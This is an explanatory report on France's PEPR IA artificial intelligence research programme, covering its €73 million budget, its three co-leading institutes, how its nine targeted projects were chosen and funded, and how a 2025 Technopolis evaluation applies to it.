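# PEPR IA: the budget, leadership and project selection of France's national AI research programme

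## The programme, its three lead institutes and the state bodies above them

PEPR IA is the French state's priority research programme on artificial intelligence. In a PEPR (*Programme et équipement prioritaire de recherche*), the state picks a subject, sets money aside and asks one or more national research institutes to organise the work. The institutes CEA, CNRS and Inria jointly lead PEPR IA, which has €73 million over six years for three themes: frugal and embedded AI (systems that need little energy or data, or that run inside devices such as sensors), trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI.

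PEPR IA's money comes from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan that covers everything from fundamental research to industrial production. The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), an office under the Prime Minister, runs the plan through four public operators. The operator for research is the French National Research Agency (ANR), whose task is to select, fund and monitor projects, according to its *L’IA en France* (2025).

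France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The government opened its second phase on 8 November 2021 with €2.2 billion in funding, €1.5 billion of it public, and aimed it mainly at getting AI into companies and public administration. PEPR IA is the fundamental research component of that phase, although it is also meant to take work as far as proofs of concept, according to CEA's press release *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024). When the programme was publicly launched in Grenoble on 25 March 2024, nine projects with more than 50 research teams were already under way.

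There were 47 PEPRs in late 2025. Researchers proposed 22 of these, the "exploratory" PEPRs, in a competition judged by an international jury. The Prime Minister directly selected the other 25, which serve strategies that the government had already adopted. PEPR IA is one of these 25, so CEA, CNRS and Inria did not have to win a competition to lead it.

### What each institute brings

CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission, contributes research geared towards industry. François Terrier, its director for PEPR IA, has headed CEA's own strategic programme on AI since 2020. SIDO Lyon's *François Terrier*, a speaker profile for a technology trade fair, lists that programme's main challenges as frugality, trust and embedded AI, which closely match the first two themes of PEPR IA.

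CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, works in every discipline, often in laboratories shared with universities. It is strong in mathematics, and its AI researchers tend to have ties to other institutions. For example, Gabriel Peyré, whom CNRS (2026) profiles in a booklet on AI, is a CNRS research director and deputy scientific director of Prairie, one of the AI institutes that the state has supported since the first phase of its strategy.

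Inria is the national institute for digital science and technology. Its scope is much narrower than that of CEA or CNRS, and it focuses much more on AI. In *AI@INRIA*, Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) counted 58 Inria project teams working directly on AI and thought that AI concerned at least half of the institute's 200 teams. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), the institute also coordinates the higher education and research side of the national AI strategy. That role extends beyond PEPR IA, and Inria does not share it with CEA and CNRS.

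### From political choice to signed contract

*Policy-design des PEPR des stratégies nationales* (Prades, Gruber and Zaparucha, 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis for the state, describes the usual path of a PEPR tied to a national strategy. PEPR IA is not among the eight programmes studied in detail, but the path is common to all PEPRs of this type.

A PEPR begins with a political choice. The executive committee of the Interministerial Council for Innovation, which the SGPI chairs, approves the subject, names the lead institutes and sets the budget. It looks for institutes with competence in the field, national reach and the ability to organise a research community. An institute can push for a subject early on, as CNRS did for quantum technologies, but the committee can reject the subject or give it to another institute before researchers start writing a proposal.

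The SGPI then sends the heads of the chosen institutes a mission letter, which it writes and signs jointly with the research ministry's directorate for research and innovation (DGRI), so in practice either office can delay it. *PEPR IA*, a short history from LISN, a computer science laboratory that shares a research team with one of the first directors, dates the letter for PEPR IA to 14 December 2022. The year must be a mistake for 2021, because the same history says the institutes sent their answer to ANR in mid-March 2022. The letter gave them two months to put a programme together.

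The institutes respond with a scoping document. Each institute names a programme director, and the directors write the document, which compares French research in the field with work abroad, sets scientific aims, describes the first projects and their schedule, and proposes a form of governance. The directors also have to consult other institutes and universities. The procedure has no formal step at which an institute can decline the mission, although the programme could not go forward without that institute's work.

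A scientific and technological committee of researchers working abroad reviews the document. The executive committee approves its members, who are proposed by the ministries, the associations of universities and the lead institutes themselves, so the institutes have some say in who judges them. The reviewers examine the science, the practical arrangements and the involvement of the French research community, and the directors then revise the document. The reviewers cannot veto a programme themselves, but their report can hold it up for months because the document moves on only once it is judged satisfactory. According to LISN, a committee of independent experts approved PEPR IA in early summer 2022 and ANR did so in the autumn.

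After the review, the executive committee decides whether to issue a letter of validation. The ministries then agree on the programme, and the Prime Minister settles any disagreement between them. The Prime Minister must also approve each component separately (the targeted projects, the open calls and the governance), so the state can accept a programme as a whole and still block part of it later. PEPR IA had a delay of this sort. In slides from 2024, Peyré listed two planned calls as waiting for a go-ahead from the CPMO, one of France 2030's ministerial steering committees, although the nine projects and the governance had had their contracts since late 2023.

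Last, ANR signs a contract for each project with the institution that coordinates it, which need not be a lead institute. Under ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d’attribution des aides des projets financés* (2021), the funding rules for all PEPRs, that institution must first supply a project description, a financial annex and a written commitment from the legal representative of every partner. ANR can refuse to sign if the file is incomplete. A university can also keep itself out of a project at this point by withholding its commitment.

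At the launch of PEPR IA, the head of the SGPI, Bruno Bonnell, said that the state sets the direction but trusts researchers to do the rest. This is a fair description of how the scientific content was written, since the directors and project teams wrote it, but a less accurate one of how the funding is controlled. The SGPI chairs the committee that opens and closes the design phase, co-signs the mission letter and gives an opinion on each award, and the Prime Minister always gives the final signature.

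### Targeted projects, open calls and community activities

Once a PEPR is running, its lead institutes have three main tools, and the balance of power differs from one to the next.

Targeted projects go to consortia that the institutes identified while designing the programme. There is no open call, so that work can start quickly on problems already identified in the scoping document. Formally, the lead institutes draft the terms of each project and hand them to a project leader, but according to Prades and colleagues, they actually write the terms with the leader they have in mind. ANR then provides the technical evaluation, the SGPI gives its opinion and the Prime Minister decides.

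For an open call, the lead institutes again draft the terms, but anyone eligible can apply. ANR publishes the call in liaison with the SGPI and runs the selection. The lead institutes propose which applications to fund, the SGPI gives an opinion, and the Prime Minister decides. Directors of the programmes that Prades and colleagues studied still felt they had little influence over the outcome, because selection depends mostly on each application's own scientific excellence and much less on how it fits the programme. There is no record of whether the directors of PEPR IA share this complaint.

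Community activities are the meetings, seminars and networks meant to turn a set of separate projects into a programme. The lead institutes have the most freedom in this area. They draft a "governance project" with its own staff and budget, the Prime Minister approves it, and ANR signs a contract for it. The institutes then organise the activities themselves. For PEPR IA, the most visible result is an annual meeting, the second of which took place in Rennes from 22 to 24 June 2026. The meeting also gives the state a chance to talk to the researchers it funds. Between the scientific talks, the timetable in PEPR IA's *Planning* lists a session with Stéphane Canu of the DGRI and Nina Landes, the national coordinator for AI at the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

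ANR often signs a programme's governance contract late. In the eight programmes of the Technopolis sample, it did so 10.6 months on average after the first project contract, so directors were managing programmes without funding for that work. PEPR IA seems to have avoided this delay, as its projects and its governance both reached the contract stage in the last months of 2023.

### Directors and committees

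Each lead institute has one programme director. Terrier has held the post for CEA from the beginning. Jamal Atif for CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria, the other two directors who answered the mission letter, have since left the role.

Karteek Alahari succeeded Schoenauer, most likely in 2023. Schoenauer was still presenting Inria's AI strategy in March 2022, and the personal web page *Karteek Alahari*, last updated in November 2023, announces Alahari's appointment as Inria's deputy scientific director for AI. The page does not mention PEPR IA, so the 2023 date assumes that the PEPR IA role and the Inria post changed hands together.

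The change at CNRS is easier to date. Prades and colleagues still listed Atif as director in July 2025. On 1 September 2025 IP Paris (2025), a group of engineering schools near Paris, announced that Atif would become its vice president for research and innovation, and a second IP Paris article lists the CNRS post at PEPR IA among Atif's earlier positions. The current programme page, CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*, names Massih-Reza Amini of the Grenoble computer science laboratory in the post. Amini probably took over in the second half of 2025, but CNRS gives no date, and lists of directors in evaluation reports can be out of date.

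A project manager helps the directors by handling the administration, organisation and finances of both PEPR IA and the PEPR on cybersecurity (CNRS Informatics, *Lucas Taligrot*). At ANR, the officer responsible for PEPR IA is Fabrice Debbasch, who also covers the PEPR on digital health.

The only committee whose membership is public is a group of five experts that the first directors assembled to help them design the programme: Francis Bach, Gabriel Peyré, Ian O'Connor, Frédéric Pétrot and Patrick Sayd. It helped sort the ideas that became the nine projects and later helped draft two open calls. LISN calls it an ad hoc committee and does not attribute any decision-making power to it.

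Neither the launch press release of PEPR IA nor the CNRS programme page mentions a steering, scientific or institutional committee. The PEPR on industrial decarbonisation, for example, has a scientific council and a committee of its parent institutions. PEPR IA may still have such bodies, since LISN refers readers to the programme's own website for details of its governance. The partners should also have a written agreement, because ANR requires one for every governance project, whatever the sum involved, and must be sent a copy. Any rule for settling disagreements between the three institutes would probably be in this agreement, but ANR's rules do not require the partners to publish it.

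### Three leaders or one

The mission letter of December 2021 entrusted PEPR IA jointly to CEA, CNRS and Inria. Since 2023, according to Prades and colleagues, each PEPR has instead had a single lead institute, the *pilote*, with any others involved as *co-pilotes*, to make clear who is responsible for coordination and management. PEPR IA's launch press release, published in 2024, calls CEA, CNRS and Inria "the three co-pilots" and names no pilot, and there is no sign that the state later put one of them in charge.

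PEPRs have between one and four lead bodies, one of which serves as the link with the ministry, according to *Les PEPR* (Villiéras, 2025), a presentation by a member of CNRS's national programmes office. Under ANR's rules, the agency pays its grants to a coordinating institution, so even a jointly run governance project should have one institution that receives the money and accounts for it. For PEPR IA, that institution may be CNRS. A staff page shows that the project manager works there, and a press article from IP Paris calls the programme "CNRS-led". This is weak evidence, however, and CNRS's own programme page puts the three institutes on the same footing.

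The case for joint leadership is that no single institute covers the subject. CEA has the links with industry and hardware, CNRS has the mathematicians and the shared laboratories, and Inria has the densest group of AI teams. François Jacq, then head of CEA, argued at the launch that international competition made it unavoidable to pool and align their efforts. LISN also speaks of "delicate institutional and geographical balances" among the teams, and one institute acting alone would have had trouble persuading the others that it had been fair. The drawback is that three directors have to agree on the terms of every call and on every list of projects to propose, and a ministry with a complaint has three institutes to deal with. However, each research project has its own contract and coordinating institution, so a quarrel among the directors could delay a call but would not by itself stop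 payments to a project that already has a contract.

More recent programmes in digital research have gone to Inria alone. In early 2024 the government gave several national institutes a second role as "programme agencies", which coordinate research in a field and propose programmes to the state. Inria was given software and algorithms, CEA electronic components, digital infrastructure and low-carbon energy, and CNRS climate, biodiversity and sustainable societies. Nacer Meddah of the Court of Auditors, France's public audit body, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the agencies apply the logic of the PEPRs systematically. According to the minutes, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 042* (2025), he added that Inria had taken a more directive approach than CNRS, and that Inria's agency had absorbed the programmes the state had already entrusted to the institute.

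The implications for PEPR IA are unclear. A poster by Inria (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the agency's eight programmes in support of France 2030 strategies. A presentation by Inria (2025) shows Fabien Le Voyer as head of the agency's AI programme, whereas Alahari directs PEPR IA for the institute. CNRS still lists three leaders. The most likely reading is that Inria's agency coordinates AI research more broadly and PEPR IA keeps its joint leadership within that field, but neither document states this explicitly.

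In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. Its subject is close to PEPR IA's trustworthy AI theme, and it is also funded under France 2030, but its leadership differs. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a CNRS information service, presents the programme as part of Inria's mission as programme agency and names no other lead institute. Nothing in the notice links the programme to PEPR IA's directors or suggests that the €13.5 million comes out of PEPR IA's €73 million budget, but the notice is only two sentences long, so a link remains possible. Inria also leads, as programme agency, a €25 million programme on the environmental footprint of digital technology, which the French government announced in June 2026.

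## How the €73 million is divided, scheduled and paid

Official sources agree that PEPR IA has €73 million, but they differ on when the programme began and how long it lasts. An older CNRS web page, *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR*, gives a duration of five years. CEA's launch press release gives six years, and CNRS's current programme page dates them from 2023 to 2029. Prades and colleagues also give six years, but starting in 2021. The entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Priority Research Programme and Equipment (PEPR) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives 2024 as the starting year.

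These dates probably mark different events. Prades and colleagues date the quantum PEPR to 2020 and the women's health PEPR to 2022, the years when design work on each began, so their date of 2021 for PEPR IA most likely refers to its mission letter. ANR signed the contracts for the nine projects in 2023, and the public launch followed in 2024. The five-year figure may come from an early plan.

Research Professional News reported at the time of the launch, in *Government's third major AI announcement in weeks includes funding for fundamental mathematics*, that the money would last until the end of 2030. That is later than CNRS's end date but could prove right for the open calls. ANR's list of projects proposed for funding under the mathematics call, *Appel à projets* (2025), dates from December 2025, and a four-year project starting in 2026 would run into 2030.

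Laboratories follow the dates in their own project's contract, and these vary. PDE-AI, a targeted project on the mathematical analysis of AI, runs from September 2023 to 31 August 2027. CAUSALI-T-AI, which works on models of cause and effect, runs from 2023 to 2029. Funding for some teams will therefore end about two years earlier than for others.

### Projects, chairs and calls

An August slide presentation by CNRS (2024) shows how the lead institutes planned to divide most of the money. About €43 million was for the nine targeted projects, about €12 million was for attractiveness chairs (funded posts meant to bring AI researchers to France or back to it), and a similar sum was for open calls. The calls were to include €6 million for the mathematics of generative AI, €2 million for the humanities and social sciences, and €4 to 5 million for further calls still under discussion.

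The targeted projects account for 59% of the total, and the chairs and the calls account for 16% each. The €73 million budget averages about €12 million a year over six years, and the €43 million for the nine targeted projects averages about €4.8 million per project.

These three parts add up to €67 million, which leaves about €6 million. The slides give rounded figures, so the remainder could be from €4.5 million to €7.5 million. LISN also mentions, without giving amounts, spending on community activities, such as the annual meeting, and on "pre-maturation", the early work of turning a research result into something a company could use. PEPR IA planned to do this work with the technology transfer companies known as SATTs.

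The missing €6 million presumably pays for governance and early technology transfer, and the amount is about right for both. Prades and colleagues compared the contracts of eight other PEPRs and found that six allocated €4 to 5 million to governance, which includes community activities. A similar amount for governance would leave PEPR IA with €1 to 2 million for early technology transfer.

The slides do not divide the €43 million among the nine projects. The average is €4.8 million, but each contract sets its own maximum, so the amounts may differ widely. ANR gives each project a code, such as ANR-23-PEIA-0008 for SHARP, which works on frugal AI. SAIF, which works on the safety of AI systems, has the code ANR-23-PEIA-0006 (slides by Chihani, 2023, *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*). ANR's open data platform, data anr, covers the AI research projects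 it funds under France 2030.

If PDE-AI received the average of €4.8 million, each of its ten institutions would have about €480,000 over four years, or €120,000 a year. According to the slides, the nine projects will also include more than 150 new doctoral theses. That is about 17 per project, or fewer than two per institution in a consortium the size of PDE-AI. The money lets existing teams take on a few more people but is spread too thinly to build new laboratories.

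### Comparison with other PEPRs

In the eight PEPRs that Prades and colleagues examined in 2025, targeted projects accounted for 45% of the budget on average, governance for 15% and open calls for 7%. About 34% was not yet under contract. PEPR IA appears at first to rely much more on targeted projects and spend much less on governance than these programmes.

| Share of budget | PEPR IA (plan, August 2024) | Quantum PEPR (contracts, 2025) | Average of eight PEPRs (contracts, 2025) |
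|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted projects | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Open calls | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| Attractiveness chairs | 16% | – | – |
| Governance | 8% or less | 8% | 15% |
| Not yet under contract | – | 0% | 34% |

Part of the difference arises because the average counts each programme equally, whatever its size. The PEPR on cultural and creative industries has 48% of its small budget in governance because that heading includes several small projects and a training centre. Without this programme, the average for governance falls to about 10%.

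The columns also measure different things, since the figures for PEPR IA are planned amounts and the others are amounts under signed contracts. In August 2024, recruitment for PEPR IA's chairs was still under way and the calls were awaiting approval. If none of the money for chairs and calls was under contract by then, €24 million, or 33% of the total, was still uncontracted, almost the same share as the average for the eight programmes.

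The quantum PEPR is a better comparison. It is also led by CEA, CNRS and Inria, and its whole budget was under contract by 2025. Its split is very close to the one planned for PEPR IA, except that the quantum programme put a third of its budget into calls alone, while PEPR IA divides that third between chairs and calls. Prades and colleagues found that the early programmes, including quantum, served as the model for later ones, which may explain the similarity.

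The quantum PEPR has a much larger budget than PEPR IA. Prades and colleagues list €150 million over five years for quantum, although their chart of contracts shows €130.7 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice as much per year as PEPR IA receives. The cybersecurity PEPR, which the same three institutes also lead, is slightly smaller than PEPR IA, with €65 million over six years. The 25 PEPRs tied to national strategies share €2 billion, an average of €80 million each, so PEPR IA's budget is fairly ordinary among them.

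The state also funds AI research in other ways, so this does not mean that the field had a low priority. In February 2025 ANR counted €938 million of state support for AI-related work in 161 projects, programmes and actions that it runs under France 2030 and the investment plans before it. These include nine "IA-clusters", centres for AI research and teaching. PEPR IA's €73 million is about 8% of that sum.

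The €73 million does not appear to have grown. Research Professional News called it an "initial budget", but CNRS's current page still lists the same figure. On 16 June 2026 the Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI from France 2030, partly for research. Xinhua's report on the announcement, *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), does not mention PEPR IA. According to Boero's *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (2026), the sum does not appear clearly in the 2027 budget bill.

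### From ANR to a laboratory

A laboratory receives its share of a grant through the project's coordinating institution, not directly from ANR. The terms are in ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides* (2021), which the agency updated in May 2024. The nine projects probably signed under an earlier edition (ANR, 2022), so some limits in their contracts may differ from those below.

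The contract sets the maximum grant, the length of the project and a schedule of yearly payments. A financial annex divides the grant among the partners and lists what each will contribute from its own resources. ANR makes the first payment within 30 days of signing. It then pays an advance each year until it has paid 90% of the grant, and pays the last 10% once it has approved the final reports and received a statement of what the partners spent.

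A project awarded the average €4.8 million over four years would therefore get advances of about €1.1 million a year, if they were equal, and a final payment of up to €480,000. The partners have to cover that last part themselves until ANR pays it. A project that spends less than planned also receives less.

The coordinating institution signs a transfer agreement with each funded partner and sends ANR a copy. A partner can let another partner manage its share, which is useful in laboratories that CNRS runs jointly with a university. Companies can join a project but cannot receive any of the grant. If the grant is over €5 million, the partners must also sign a consortium agreement within 12 months, covering matters such as the division of tasks and the ownership of results. Below that threshold, a consortium without companies does not need one. The average PEPR IA project falls just below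 the threshold.

#### What the money can buy

The grant covers 100% of eligible costs, including equipment, travel, consumables, patents, services from outside suppliers and the salaries of people working on the project. A laboratory can use the money to fit out a room but not to construct a building.

The main restriction is on paying civil servants, who include most permanent researchers at French universities and at CNRS. The grant can pay their salaries only if they help run the programme or one of its projects, and these salaries cannot normally exceed 40% of eligible spending. Other civil servants on a project can receive bonuses and overtime from the grant, but their employers continue to pay their salaries. The grant can also pay up to €50,000 a year for someone to take over a researcher's teaching.

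Much of the money therefore goes to people on temporary contracts, such as doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers. The full cost of the research is more than €73 million, because the institutions also provide the time of their permanent researchers.

Institutions can use part of the grant for general administrative overheads, as a flat charge of up to 20% of their other eligible spending. A project that spends all of its €4.8 million could use up to €800,000 for overheads, which leaves €4 million for the research itself.

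Some of the money may come from the European Union. ANR's rules list the PEPRs among the measures for which France can claim reimbursement from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility, the fund set up after the Covid-19 pandemic. Any reimbursement goes to the French state and does not change what a laboratory receives. But a project cannot charge the same costs to another EU programme, and ANR can ask the coordinating institution about its other European funding.

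#### Reports, changes and sanctions

Each project's leader combines the partners' progress reports into a single document and sends it to ANR. The agency also meets the teams. For example, it held an official kickoff meeting with SHARP on 25 April 2024, some weeks after the project's second internal meeting, and an annual review on 3 September 2025.

Each partner also prepares a statement of its spending, which its accountant or auditor must certify. The final scientific report is due within two months of the project's end. ANR can inspect the accounts and the laboratories during the project and for up to two years after the request for the final payment.

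The partners can move up to 30% of the grant between equipment, staff and running costs as long as they inform ANR. Larger shifts need the agency's approval. The partners cannot change the project's purpose at all.

If a project falls well behind schedule or its coordinating institution breaks the rules, the state can suspend payments or demand money back, but only after ANR has heard the institution's side. Under the rules, the programme directors have no part in this procedure, although they are best placed to notice that a line of research is no longer worth pursuing.

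The targeted projects have 59% of the budget. The directors whom Prades and colleagues interviewed thought it very difficult to stop or redirect such a project once ANR had signed the contract. If the same is true of PEPR IA, its directors have had little control over that money since autumn 2023. They could still respond to later developments in AI through the chairs and the calls, especially the €4 to 5 million for further calls, whose subjects they had not yet settled in August 2024.

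## How nine projects were chosen without an open call

The choices that committed 59% of PEPR IA's budget were made in the first three months of its design. CNRS's *Plan IA* (2022), a set of slides from 1 February 2022, confirms that the mission letter was dated 14 December 2021, not 2022. The slides describe PEPR IA as a programme in preparation and give a deadline of 14 February for submitting the file. The institutes submitted it about a month late.

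The slides also show that by the start of February the institutes had settled on around ten fundamental research projects, each funded for four or five years and each on one of five themes: frugal AI, embedded AI, decentralised AI, trustworthy AI and the mathematical foundations. The themes came almost unchanged from the research priorities of the national strategy. The directors still had to choose the subjects within each theme and the teams to work on them.

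### From 252 responses to nine subjects

Two months was too short for a competition, so the three directors at the time launched what LISN calls an "express national consultation" and sent it through bodies that French AI researchers already belonged to. These included research networks, the "3IA" institutes (AI institutes that the state selected in the first phase of its strategy), the coordinators of failed bids for 3IA status, and centres that had declared themselves AI institutes. Including the last two groups extended the consultation beyond the sites that the state already supported, but a researcher with no link to any of these bodies could still have missed it.

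The request for ideas drew 252 responses. The directors sorted them with help from their five experts and identified nine subjects. The only criterion LISN mentions is "sufficient critical mass", meaning enough researchers working on each subject. The responses were ideas, not applications, and one project could draw on many of them, so nine out of 252 is not a success rate.

Nine consortia then each wrote a proposal of a few pages. LISN does not explain how the respondents became nine consortia or who picked the leaders, although this step determined who would receive the money. The directors probably had the leaders in mind already, as is usual for targeted projects.

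CEA's press release calls the process open, while CNRS's *Launch of an Artificial Intelligence research programme* mentions only "community input". The process was open to ideas, but nobody outside the nine consortia could apply for the €43 million. PEPR IA explained in a later call that targeted projects are for research communities already organised around well-defined themes, while open calls are for existing but scattered communities. Consulting existing networks is a sensible way to find organised communities, but it also favours researchers who were already well connected.

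### Two years to a contract

The directors sent the nine short proposals to ANR together with the scoping document. Independent experts approved the file in early summer 2022, and ANR approved it in the autumn. The consortia wrote full proposals only after these approvals, and submitted them in March and April 2023. After some rounds of revision, ANR signed the contracts in autumn 2023.

The process began with nine subjects and ended with nine projects. The reviewers may have changed the projects' content, but there is no sign that they added or removed any. The real selection therefore took place among three directors and five advisers before mid-March 2022.

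The main official argument for targeted projects is speed, and PEPR IA's dates support it only in part. The directors produced their file in three months, the same as for the quantum PEPR and less than the 4.6-month average in the eight programmes that Prades and colleagues examined. But the contracts came a year after ANR's approval. PEPR IA took 21 to 24 months from mission letter to contract, compared with about 22 months in the eight programmes when the average lengths of each stage are added up. An open call would have required the same approvals plus time for applications and judging, so the directors did save some time, though less than their quick start suggests.

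### The nine projects

SHARP's *Partners*, PDE-AI's *Direction and consortium*, HOLIGRAIL's *Partners* and FOUNDRY's website each name a coordinator. Marianne Clausel, whose web page is *Main recent academic projects*, leads CAUSALI-T-AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of AI research in Lyon by Abry, Borgnat and colleagues (2025), names the leader of ADAPTING.

| Project | Subject | Leader | Leader's institution |
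|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Machine learning that needs little data or computing power | Rémi Gribonval | Inria and ENS de Lyon |
| FOUNDRY | Robustness and reliability of machine learning | Panayotis Mertikopoulos | CNRS/Inria team in Grenoble |
| CAUSALI-T-AI | Cause and effect in machine learning | Marianne Clausel | – |
| PDE-AI | Numerical analysis, optimal control and optimal transport for AI | Antonin Chambolle | CNRS, at Université Paris-Dauphine |
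| REDEEM | Decentralised learning that resists failures and protects privacy | – | – |
| SAIF | Formal methods for safe AI | – | – |
| HOLIGRAIL | Compact models and number formats for efficient hardware | Olivier Sentieys | Université de Rennes and Inria |
| ADAPTING | Adaptive electronic architectures for embedded AI | Alberto Bosio | École Centrale de Lyon |
| EMERGENCES | New models of computation close to the physics of electronics | – | – |

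Several leaders work in joint teams, so their affiliation does not always show which institution holds the contract with ANR. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* applies formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification, when engineers specify, design and validate an AI system.

The nine subjects fit together more neatly than those of competition winners normally would. A CNRS diagram gives each project its own place on a range from mathematical concepts to electronics. For example, HOLIGRAIL adapts training methods and compilers to efficient hardware, ADAPTING works on new architectures for that hardware, and EMERGENCES looks for entirely different ways to compute. The directors could plan this division because they chose the subjects first and had the proposals written afterwards.

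According to LISN, more than half of the programme's doctoral students, who will number at least 150, will have supervisors from two teams in the same project. Joint supervision gives the teams a practical reason to work together, which a shared budget alone might not.

The available addresses support LISN's description of a geographical balance. Of the five leaders whose institution appears in the table, only Chambolle works in Paris; the others are in Lyon, Grenoble and Rennes. Half of PDE-AI's ten institutions are outside the Paris region. Lyon is particularly well represented, with researchers in at least five of the nine projects, according to Abry and colleagues. But LISN does not mention how the directors weighed balance against scientific merit, or whether any strong team was left out for the sake of balance.

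### Links between the selectors and the projects

The lead institutes selected projects that include their own researchers. CNRS and Inria have staff in most of the consortia with a public list of partners, and CEA has one team in SHARP and two in HOLIGRAIL. This was hard to avoid, because so many French AI researchers work for one of the three institutes or in a laboratory run jointly by one of them and a university.

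There is less evidence about individuals. The clearest link is that Schoenauer, Inria's director at the time of the selection, belonged to a team called TAU, which *Main recent academic projects* lists among the partners of CAUSALI-T-AI. This does not establish that Schoenauer works on the project or argued for it. The full membership list of PDE-AI includes none of the three original directors or the five experts. The partner pages of SHARP and HOLIGRAIL do not name them either, but these pages list only team representatives, so a link remains possible.

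Similar overlaps exist among people who had no known part in the selection. The Grenoble laboratory of Amini, the current CNRS director, hosts FOUNDRY's coordinating team and another partner of CAUSALI-T-AI. Prades and colleagues list Sonia Ben Mokhtar as a director of the cybersecurity PEPR, and Inria's *Programme Mardi 3 février*, the timetable of a February 2026 meeting, lists her as a speaker for REDEEM.

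Neither LISN's history nor CEA's press release mentions a conflict-of-interest rule, such as requiring experts to step aside when the directors discussed ideas from the experts' own teams. The directors may have had one without publishing it. The independent experts who reviewed the file in 2022 provided some protection, but LISN mentions only the nine proposals and the scoping document in that file, so the reviewers probably could not compare the chosen subjects with the ideas the directors had set aside.

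### The Technopolis evaluation of July 2025

Prades and colleagues spent the first half of 2025 studying how the state and the institutes had designed the PEPRs tied to national strategies. ANR commissioned the evaluation at the request of the SGPI and the committee that monitors the state's investment plans. The evaluators chose eight programmes that differed in subject and maturity, and PEPR IA was not among them. They read the mission letters, scoping documents, expert reviews, validation letters and governance contracts. They also held 16 interviews about individual programmes with directors, national strategy coordinators and some scientific council members. They held nine more with heads of institutes and government officials.

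The evaluators had no access to documents from before the mission letters. Several important officials had also changed jobs, particularly at the SGPI, so the evaluators had to reconstruct the earliest decisions from press kits and memories. Their account of the directors' work is better supported, although much of it comes from the directors themselves, who had good reason to stress how little time and help they got.

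The evaluators credit the directors with involving researchers across the country. The PEPRs on industrial decarbonisation and biotherapies held working groups with more than 100 laboratories. The PEPR on low-carbon mobility sent a questionnaire to the academic groups in its field, and the one on digital agroecology asked for letters of intent, which brought in teams with no connection to the existing networks. The evaluators also found the resulting programmes scientifically solid. They based this on the quality of the scoping documents, since they were evaluating the design of the programmes and not the research results.

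They judged the design process much more harshly, rating its overall quality as low. Directors typically had about two months to design a kind of programme that was new to them, with no common guidance, and then waited many months for a decision, sometimes with no news. They did not record why they chose some projects over others, or at least did not share their reasons outside the group that wrote the scoping document. Targeted projects were hard to stop or redirect, and the programmes had no second round for starting new ones. The programmes also did not plan for what would happen to their teams and networks when funding ended.

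### How far these findings fit PEPR IA

PEPR IA fits the finding on national mobilisation, with 252 responses and teams from all over the country. It also fits the finding on haste, as its mission letter arrived eleven days before Christmas. The quantum PEPR's letter had also arrived in December, a year earlier.

The haste may have done less damage to PEPR IA than to other programmes. It had three directors and five experts, whereas Prades and colleagues describe PEPRs designed by only two directors. They also concluded that the standard format worked better in fields that were already well organised. French AI research had institutes and networks by 2021, so it probably suited the format better than a less organised field would have.

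The criticism about undocumented choices mostly applies to PEPR IA. LISN has published the main steps, the number of responses and the names of the experts, but not the subjects the directors rejected or their reasons. With two of the three original directors gone, those reasons are also harder to recover.

It is less clear how rigid the nine projects are. LISN notes that generative AI was still little known when the directors designed the programme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the nine subjects went to ANR, and none of the nine titles mentions generative AI. But the consortia wrote their full proposals only in spring 2023, so they had a chance to react. By 2024 CNRS listed frugal and reusable generative models among SHARP's aims, and SHARP plans to demonstrate the training of compact transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, at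 low cost. A consortium could evidently take up a new topic within its own subject. There is no record of the directors trying to end a project or move its money to another, so it is unclear whether they could.

It is also hard to judge how well the projects are planning for the end of their funding. The HOLIGRAIL team plans to feed its results into DeepGreen, a national platform for running deep learning on embedded systems, and the programme has set money aside for early technology transfer. These arrangements would help put results to use but would not keep a consortium together after its funding stops. Prades and colleagues recommended that PEPRs start preparing an exit plan two years before they end. For PDE-AI, whose contract runs out in August 2027, that meant starting by August 2025, and there is no public sign of such a plan.

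Two other criticisms apply less to PEPR IA. The evaluators found that national strategies and their PEPRs were often poorly connected, but PEPR IA took its themes directly from the AI strategy. They also found that PEPRs rarely worked together, but Inria's timetable for February 2026 lists a joint workshop on the resilience and confidentiality of AI, led by researchers from PEPR IA and the cybersecurity PEPR.

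The evaluators' remark that companies had little part in the design is plausible for PEPR IA, because every consultation channel LISN names is academic. But industry does have some part in the projects themselves, since one of FOUNDRY's six teams is a joint team of Inria, the engineering school ENSAE and the advertising company Criteo.

### Following up the nine projects

SHARP's website gives the date of ANR's 2025 review of the project but not the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency asked for changes.

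The consortia also hold their own meetings. PDE-AI held a two-day annual meeting in Paris in March 2025 and a shorter one online that October. About 30 members of SHARP spent part of a week in December 2025 looking for research topics that several of its teams could share. Some meetings involve more than one project, such as the workshop that SHARP and FOUNDRY organised in Lyon in June 2025 on machine learning that is both frugal and robust.

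The whole programme meets at the PEPR IA Days, first held from 18 to 20 March 2025 at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Paris. In slides from August 2024, CNRS had announced the event as a meeting open to the entire research community, with first results from the projects and discussions with companies and the state's AI clusters. The slides already listed some achievements, including two CNRS medals for researchers, a competition in verifying neural networks and a new open-source program for explaining AI decisions. The projects had had their contracts for less than a year by then, so the medals must largely be for earlier work.

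PEPR IA holds meetings where researchers present their progress, but ANR still checks each project itself. The programme announced the second edition of these meetings, held in Rennes in June 2026, as a review of its first nine projects.

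## The open calls and the chairs for researchers from abroad

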